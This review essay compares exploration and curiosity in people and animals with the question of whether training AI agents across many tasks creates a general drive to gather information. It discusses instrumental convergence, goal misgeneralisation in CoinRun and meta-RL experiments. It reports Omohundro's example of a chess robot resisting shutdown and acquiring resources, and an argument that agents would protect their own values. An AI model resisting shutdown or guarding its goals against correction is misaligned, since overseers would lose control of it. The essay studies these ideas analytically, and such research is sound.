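Jach, Cools and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in information demand have a low dimensional structure*, gave nine tasks and 15 personality measures to 820 people. They found that one dimension captured what the tasks had in common, ranging from people whose exploration was directed by uncertainty to people who explored more randomly. This dimension describes how people explore rather than how much, since someone at either end might try many options.

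Witte and colleagues found that directed and value-guided exploration rose together, with a correlation of 0.64, and note that Jach and colleagues found them at opposite ends of one factor. The two results may agree more than this contrast suggests, because a higher value-guided score in Witte and colleagues' models means less random choice. In their data, too, directed exploration therefore rises as randomness falls.

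Personality predicted where people fell on the dimension that Jach and colleagues found. Need for cognition, thrill seeking, stress tolerance, extraversion and behavioural inhibition were better predictors than openness to experience and "joyous exploration", two of the traits most closely associated with curiosity. Jach and colleagues conclude that "curiosity" covers a collection of processes, only some of which affect both questionnaire answers and behaviour in tasks.

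Exploration tends to be more consistent across tasks that are nearly the same. In *Individual differences in exploration and persistence*, Dale and colleagues used two simple searches for reward. In one, people searched a grid, and in the other they could stay with a small reward or press a button that might take them to a larger one. According to Anvari and colleagues, exploration in the two tasks correlated at 0.48 and 0.64 in two rather small samples.

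People can explore inconsistently even when two tasks have the same structure. Anvari and colleagues describe an experiment by Wu and others in which people searched for rewards on a spatial grid and then among abstract patterns with the same arrangement of rewards. Random exploration correlated at 0.43 between the two tasks, but directed exploration correlated at only 0.18. If directed exploration is the part that seeks information, then the less consistent kind is also the one most relevant to a general tendency to explore.

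Koutstaal found better agreement between tasks by using the same measure in each. Students saw two items at once, such as two household objects, and thought of unusual uses for either one. They could switch between the items at any time. Other tasks had the same layout but asked them to make words from letters (the anagram task) or interpret ambiguous shapes. In a pilot with 48 students, the number of switches had an average correlation of 0.55 across pairs of tasks. In the main experiment, the average was 0.39 excluding the anagram task, which hardly correlated with the others.

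An earlier study by Mekern and others, which Koutstaal describes, found much less agreement across tasks. It used five search tasks but had to define switching differently in each, and only one of the ten pairs of tasks showed a significant correlation. Using the same measure in every task may therefore make it easier to detect consistency. Koutstaal's measure may also capture something narrower than exploration, such as a preference for variety, because a student could switch items without learning anything.

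The students also adapted to their tasks. In the pilot, they switched items after 69% of their answers when the task was open-ended and 47% when it had definite solutions. People can thus keep the same ranking in how often they switch even when everyone switches more on one task than on another.

Laboratory tasks may also miss a tendency to explore that appears in everyday life. Anvari and colleagues suggest that fear, enjoyment and long-standing habits could make people more consistent across real choices than across abstract games. They cite a study in which more extraverted people explored more in their daily lives, as measured by their movements and phone contacts. But such correlations can come from opportunity as well as curiosity, since a person who travels a lot also encounters more unfamiliar food.

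### Carrying a search habit into the next task

A person can also carry a way of searching from one task to the next, even if there is no lasting trait. *Search in External and Internal Spaces* (Hills, Todd and Goldstone, 2008) tested this with 41 students. The students first looked for words in sets of letters, as in Scrabble. They could leave a set whenever they liked, but had to wait 15 seconds for the next one. Next, they steered an icon around a blank screen to find hidden pixels, then returned to the word game.

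For 19 students, the pixels lay in four large patches, so it helped to keep turning and search near a find. For the other 22, they lay in hundreds of tiny patches, so it helped to move on. When the students returned to the word game, those who had searched the large patches spent 17.1 seconds longer on each letter set than before, while the others spent 16.3 seconds less. Neither the number of pixels found nor the number of keys pressed explained the difference.

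Individual differences carried over as well. Students who had covered more of the screen left letter sets sooner, whichever kind of patches they had searched. This effect was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35, though the estimate is imprecise because the sample was only 41 students.

In *The Central Executive as a Search Process* (2010), Hills and colleagues repeated the experiment with the letter sets in random order. Among the 67 students analysed, those who had searched large patches spent 85.6 seconds on each letter set, compared with 70.0 seconds for those who had searched tiny ones. In a second experiment, students could see the pixels from the start and only had to collect them. The patches then had no effect on the word game, so the effect apparently depends on searching for the pixels, not just moving around and collecting them.

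Hills and colleagues conclude that people have a general search process that controls when they keep looking in one place and when they move on. The students may also have carried over an expectation about patch size, since after finding pixels in large patches, they acted as if words came in large patches too. Todd and Hills (2020) note that useful things often come in patches and that people expect them to, so this would usually be a reasonable guess. It had no basis here, because the arrangement of pixels gave no information about the letter sets.

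The habit didn't necessarily help. Students who had searched large patches took an average of 821 seconds to complete the word game, while those who had searched tiny patches took 670. Every student had searched one kind or the other, so we can't tell whether large patches slowed students down, tiny ones sped them up, or both. Koutstaal also cites a 2021 study by Anvari and Marchiori as evidence against this kind of carry-over, so the effect may depend on details of the tasks. Both of the original experiments took place within single sessions, so they don't show how long the effect lasts.

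### Exploration as a trait in animals

Biologists call an animal behaviour repeatable if differences between individuals persist when they are tested again. In *The Repeatability of Behaviour* (2009), Bell, Hankison and Laskowski combined 759 estimates from many species and found an average repeatability of 0.37. This average covers many behaviours besides exploration, but it gives an idea of how noisy such tests are. If two tests each had a repeatability of 0.37, a true correlation of 0.5 between the behaviours they measure would appear as about 0.19.

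Researchers commonly test exploration by placing an animal in an unfamiliar room or giving it an unfamiliar object. The two tests sometimes give consistent results. Verbeek, Drent and Wiepkema reported in 1994 that young male great tits that were quick to explore a new room also tended to approach new objects quickly. But in *How Not to Measure Boldness* (2012), Carter and colleagues found that wild baboons' responses to unfamiliar food did not match their responses to a threat, although biologists had used both to measure boldness.

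Fear makes such tests hard to interpret. An animal that stays away from a new object may be frightened rather than uninterested, and one that moves quickly around a new room may be looking for a way out. Two tests can therefore give different results because they provoke different amounts of fear, even if the animals' interest in new things is the same in both.

Hills and colleagues rely on a different kind of evidence, similarities between species. In animals from nematode worms to mammals, brain systems that use dopamine help control the search for food. In mammals, dopamine also affects attention and the pursuit of goals. Hills and colleagues argue that mechanisms for finding food later came to control searches in the mind. If so, people and many other animals share machinery for balancing exploration and exploitation. But that machinery could adjust a search to its expected rewards without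 making an animal want information that brings no reward.

### Paying for information that has no use

Better evidence for a shared drive comes from people and animals that seek information they can't use. In a 2009 experiment by Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, monkeys could choose between a signal that revealed whether they were about to get a large or a small drink of water and a signal that told them nothing. They preferred the informative signal, although their choice had no effect on the drink. Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin later found that monkeys would give up some water to learn the outcome early.

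People also seek information they cannot use. In an experiment described in *Real or bogus*, 55% of participants were willing to pay to learn which lottery had determined their earnings. Those who would pay more also gave fewer correct answers in a computer security quiz, so this kind of curiosity may be linked to behaviour elsewhere. In other experiments, people have risked electric shocks to satisfy their curiosity.

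These results show that many people and at least some monkeys value information beyond its use in decisions, but not that people want as much information as possible. Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) let 257 people find out early about one of two random prizes that would both count towards their income. Someone who wanted to reduce uncertainty as much as possible would always ask about the more uncertain prize. Participants varied widely in how much a prize's uncertainty and its value affected their requests.

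Later experiments changed this task so that the information did affect rewards. According to *Inefficient prioritization of task-relevant attributes during instrumental information demand*, people still gathered information inefficiently and earned much less as a result. They may have kept a preference unrelated to usefulness, or they may not have worked out which information would help. Their efficiency was also related to need for cognition and extraversion, two of the traits that predicted exploration in the study by Jach and colleagues.

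Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, distinguish two reasons for wanting information that has no practical use. One is curiosity, the wish to answer a question that has caught a person's attention. The other is the pleasure of thinking about good news, which also leads people to avoid bad news. For example, an investor who checks a share price every hour when it is rising but ignores it when it is falling is seeking pleasant thoughts. To test for a drive to seek information whether the news is good or bad, experimenters therefore need to offer some information that is likely to please and some that is likely to be unwelcome.

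The bandit experiments by Witte and colleagues provide some evidence against a strong drive of this kind. In both sessions of the restless bandit, people on average avoided the less familiar options, although simulations showed that seeking them out would have earned considerably more. In the Horizon task, they avoided uncertainty less when they had six choices left than when they had one, as we would expect if they were sensitive to how useful the information might be. Choosing an unfamiliar option in a bandit puts reward at risk, whereas the participants in Kobayashi and Ravaioli's task lost nothing by asking. People may therefore be curious when seeking information risks nothing, but still avoid it when they have to risk reward to get it.

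## From a transferable skill to a general drive

Monkeys that give up water for useless information show that a drive to find things out can exist. Whether training on many tasks would produce such a drive in an artificial agent is another matter. The argument that it would has five steps:

1. Information helps with most goals.
2. Training on many tasks therefore reinforces gathering it.
3. The network comes to represent this tendency separately from any one goal.
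4. The tendency persists when the goal changes.
5. The agent then gathers information for its own sake, even where it doesn't help.

The argument builds on Bostrom's point about shared intermediate goals, which Omohundro made earlier in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). It also builds on Ngo and colleagues' account of how a useful means could become a goal in itself. Their example is acquiring resources, so the argument extends their reasoning to information.

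### Information helps with most goals

Omohundro uses "drives" for tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, is a chess robot that resists being switched off, because it could then play no more chess, and acquires space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. His list does not include gathering information, and the nearest item is a drive to understand oneself before changing one's own program. Bostrom does include gathering information, but he adds that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and that an agent may prefer to have less knowledge if acquiring or keeping it requires many resources.

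Information also differs from resources in that its usefulness depends more on the goal, which weakens the analogy. A cook and a fire inspector can both use the same electricity, but they need different information. Some facts do serve many goals, such as the layout of the kitchen or the effects of one's own actions, but an agent soon learns most of these and then has no reason to keep looking for them.

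Omohundro and Bostrom also have in mind agents that pursue something because they have worked out that it would help them. Such an agent would stop gathering information once it expected no further benefit. Bostrom remarks that we wouldn't normally say people have a "drive" to file tax returns, although most have good reason to file them. The usefulness of information is therefore a reason to expect skill at gathering it, and the argument still needs an account of how training could turn that skill into a general drive.

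### Training can discourage exploration

Ngo and colleagues note that training can reinforce a means that isn't perfectly correlated with reward, since the network can learn narrow exceptions. Training should therefore reinforce looking around if it raises reward in most training tasks.

Norman and Clune built First-Explore, which uses separate policies for exploring and exploiting, to address the opposite case, where training teaches an agent not to explore, as it did with RL² in the bandit. An agent that can't yet use what it finds loses reward by exploring, so it stops exploring and never gets the experience it would need to learn.

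In their Dark Treasure Rooms, for example, an agent moves blindly around a grid with hidden reward locations. Each location has a reward drawn evenly from the range −4 to 2, so a third of them are positive, with an average of 1, and the average over all locations is −1. Suppose the agent visits a new location once and returns in each of k later episodes only if the reward was positive. The visit is then worth, on average,

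$$-1+\frac{k}{3}$$

which is positive only if k is greater than 3. An agent that hasn't learned to return to good locations loses reward by moving at all. Over ten episodes, RL² earned an average of 0.2 and rarely moved, while First-Explore earned 2.0. In a more complex maze, RL² learned to spin on the spot and earned exactly 0. First-Explore earned 0.47, where perfect play would earn at most 0.64.

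First-Explore avoids the trap by scoring its exploration policy only on how well the exploitation policy does afterwards. Once both are trained, a search determines how many episodes to spend exploring before switching to exploitation. Norman and Clune suggest that with a suitable curriculum the method could develop "an analogue of curiosity", but their experiments don't test this.

The trap is a serious objection, but it doesn't apply to every task. When Norman and Clune changed the rewards so that exploring no longer meant giving anything up, RL² did well on the bandit and moved around the treasure rooms. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, argue that reward alone produces exploration if the agent can remember what it learns and use it again. They trained a small language model to estimate the value of each action, with no bonus for exploring.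 Each environment stayed the same for n episodes on average. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the model's results on a three-armed bandit were:

| Average episodes before the arms change | Trained model | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 |

Cutting the model's memory from 1,024 tokens to 32 also reduced its score to about chance. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration vanishes without recurring structure or memory. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they measured exploration mainly by reward. When the arms change after every episode, Thompson sampling does no better than chance either, so a model that kept exploring could have scored the same as one that stopped.

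The model also learned from records of random actions rather than from its own behaviour, so it could not deprive itself of exploratory experience, as RL² did in the treasure rooms. The study therefore shows that training on reward can teach exploration, but not that an agent learning by its own trial and error would avoid this problem.

One result from Rentschler and Roberts suggests another source of exploration. When the training objective ignored all reward after the current episode, the bandit agent still varied its choices at first, then varied them less as evidence accumulated, with no appreciable loss of reward. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to an effect like Thompson sampling, in which the network's choices vary almost at random while it has little evidence. Such exploration does not need to be reinforced for its later benefits. But in a grid world, where finding the goal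 takes several steps, ignoring later episodes lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408.

### Is exploration separate from the goal inside the network?

An agent that explores under twenty different goals may have a single internal drive to explore that operates under any goal. Or it may follow a rule such as "when unsure how to reach the current goal, look for the missing information". This rule would also produce exploration under all twenty goals, and perhaps under a new one, but the agent would have no separate drive to explore that could persist without those goals.

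Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, found a mechanism much like this rule in an algorithm called SGCRL. The agent has a single goal state and never receives a reward. It learns to represent each state s by a list of numbers, ψ(s), so that states likely to follow one another have similar lists. The policy then acts as though it were earning

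$$r(s)=\psi(s)^{\top}\psi(g)$$

where g is the goal. This number is high when a state resembles the goal in the agent's own representation.

At first almost every state resembles the goal, because the agent hasn't learned to tell them apart. As the agent passes through an area without finding the goal, the states there become less similar to the goal, so it moves on to places it hasn't ruled out. Once it reaches the goal, the same process makes the states along the successful route more similar to the goal, so the agent starts to repeat that route and stops exploring.

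Bastankhah and colleagues checked this by altering the representations directly. When they gave a patch of floor the same representation as the goal, the agent often detoured to the patch, even on successful trips to the real goal. When they gave one room the opposite representation, the agent avoided the room and found another way round. In a simplified version, they also set an imaginary goal that matched no real state, and the agent still worked its way through the rooms, with no reward and nothing to find. Its exploration came entirely from pursuing a goal, though it might well look like curiosity to an observer.

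SGCRL learns within one environment, and Bastankhah and colleagues studied only goal-reaching tasks. Their result shows that exploration need not be a separate tendency, but it doesn't show that RL² works the same way. Most research on agents that learn across tasks has looked at other parts of the question. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compares the internal states of RL² agents with Bayes-optimal beliefs. Its tasks include bandits and the Tiger problem, in which an agent can listen for clues before choosing between two doors, one with a tiger behind it. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examines Transformers that learned to find rewards in new mazes. The Transformers encoded the maze's layout but showed no sign of standard value learning or of planning ahead. In tree-shaped mazes, the researchers could read a location's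 value from the network only when the location was within two or three steps of the reward.

These studies examine what an agent knows about its task. To show that exploration is separate from this knowledge, researchers would have to find a pattern of activity that accompanies exploring under several goals, then suppress it while the agent pursues another goal. If the agent stopped exploring but could still reach places it already knew, the pattern would be a good candidate for a general tendency to explore. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a similar test for curiosity, in which experimenters remove the internal signal that is supposed to cause a preference for informative actions, and the preference should then disappear.

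Simplicity is still a reason to expect a shared tendency to explore. Ngo and colleagues suggest that training may favour goals with fewer restrictions because a network can represent them more simply, as "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English". By the same reasoning, "gather information" is simpler than a separate search habit for every goal. But "find out what the present goal requires" is also fairly simple, and it earns more reward wherever useless searches reduce reward. Norman and Clune showed that one network can hold separate policies for exploring and exploiting that share everything except their final layer, though the designers imposed this separation.

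### Persistence and the CoinRun precedent

Experiments that directly test whether exploration persists when the goal changes have had mixed results. PAPRIKA improved a language model's success on a bandit game left out of its training, whereas MetaBFM's reward-following mode mostly repeated its first attempt when the reward changed. Research on goal misgeneralisation provides a better-known precedent for learned behaviour continuing after it stops serving its purpose. In such cases, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

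In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it always lay at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline, and suggests that the small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava.

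Langosco and colleagues also ran the experiment in which an agent kept collecting keys it no longer needed. This behavior is closer to information gathering, because a key, like a fact, is a means to something else. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues think collecting keys may have been easier to learn because keys were more frequent targets than boxes.

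These experiments show that agents can keep pursuing a means to reward after it stops being useful. They are weaker evidence about what happens when the reward function changes, because only the layout changed in both games. The agents' networks also had no memory, so they could not learn during a level that running right or collecting keys no longer led to reward, as an agent like RL² might.

The training levels also gave the CoinRun agent no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level, because the two were always together. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. Information and reward are unlikely to coincide so perfectly across varied tasks, because looking around takes time and is often unnecessary.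 But an imperfect correlation can still leave a habit. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the reward at random within a region near one corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Keys are also easy to recognise, whereas whether something is informative depends on what the agent already knows. A network might instead learn an easier substitute, such as opening containers or entering rooms. That routine could well persist, but it wouldn't lead the agent to investigate an unfamiliar kind of object.

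CoinRun also complicates the search for a drive inside the network. Langosco and colleagues changed the wall at the end of the level so that the agent could pass through it. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the part of it that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the coin. A network might likewise contain a signal that tracks new information but doesn't control what the agent does.

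### Information for its own sake

Ngo and colleagues note that, on a strict definition, an agent has something as a final goal only if it pursues it even when it isn't useful for anything else. A simple model shows why transfer can't establish this. Suppose an agent makes an observation whenever

$$VOI+\lambda\,IG>c$$

where VOI is the value of the information before subtracting any cost, IG is the information gain in bits, c is the reward the agent gives up by looking, and λ is how much reward it would sacrifice for one bit it can't use. An agent with only a skill has λ = 0, and one with a general drive has λ above 0. When the information is worth more than it costs, both agents look. Success under a new reward is therefore compatible with any value of λ from 0 upwards, however unrelated the reward is.

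The lamp in the room with eight boxes distinguishes them. Its 3 bits don't help the agent find the prize, and when the agent has four openings and the prize is always in boxes 1 to 4, using the lamp reduces expected reward by 0.25. The agent therefore uses it only if λ is above 0.25/3, or about 0.083. Training on this task would discourage any stronger drive but have no effect on a weaker one. If getting useless information never reduced reward in any training task, training would put no limit on λ.

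This is probably the best case for a general drive. Such training would not penalise the drive, just as the original CoinRun levels did not penalise running to the end. It would not favour the drive either, so the outcome would depend on which tendency the network learns more easily. The effect of moving a few coins suggests an easy experiment to see whether any drive disappears when a small share of training tasks penalise gathering information and make that information useless.

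A capable agent that noticed such a drive might keep it. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to correct irrational behaviour, including using resources with no compensating benefit, but he measures benefit by the system's own values, which he also expects it to protect. An agent that valued information for its own sake would therefore see nothing to correct in gathering facts it had no other use for, while one that explored only out of habit would have reason to stop. His argument bears on whether a drive would last, but not on whether training would create one.

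### Where the three accounts differ

The table compares a routine tied to the training rewards, a transferable skill and a general drive. The last column covers agents trained on task rewards and excludes those rewarded directly for exploring.

| Case | Routine | Skill | General drive | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar reward, useful information | Searches the usual places | Searches where it helps | Searches where it helps, perhaps for longer | Filled: RL² on bandits, among many others, but all three accounts fit |
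| Familiar reward, useless information | Searches if the scene resembles training | Stops, or never starts | Keeps looking, even at some cost | Partly filled: an XLand agent stopped moving its cubes once they were in place |
| Unfamiliar reward, useful information | Searches the old places | Searches new places | Searches widely | Partly filled: MetaBFM's reward-following mode repeated its old behaviour; PAPRIKA did better on a new game, but with a similar kind of reward |
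| Unfamiliar reward, useless information | Repeats old movements | Stops after a few looks at most | Investigates new things at a cost | Empty |

In the last case, as in AdA's Don't Peek task, a few early looks would be poor evidence of a drive. An experimenter would need to repeat the task until the agent had ample opportunity to learn that looking never helps, then count how often it still looked.

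Amayuelas and colleagues propose giving the agent a choice between equally good actions, which can reveal a weak preference for information. Penalizing the more informative action, and increasing the penalty until the agent stops choosing it, would then give an estimate of λ, the strength of that preference. The information should concern things that training never rewarded the agent for finding. The test should also include tasks where looking does help. An agent caught in the trap described by Norman and Clune would ignore useless information too, but only because it had never learned to look for anything.
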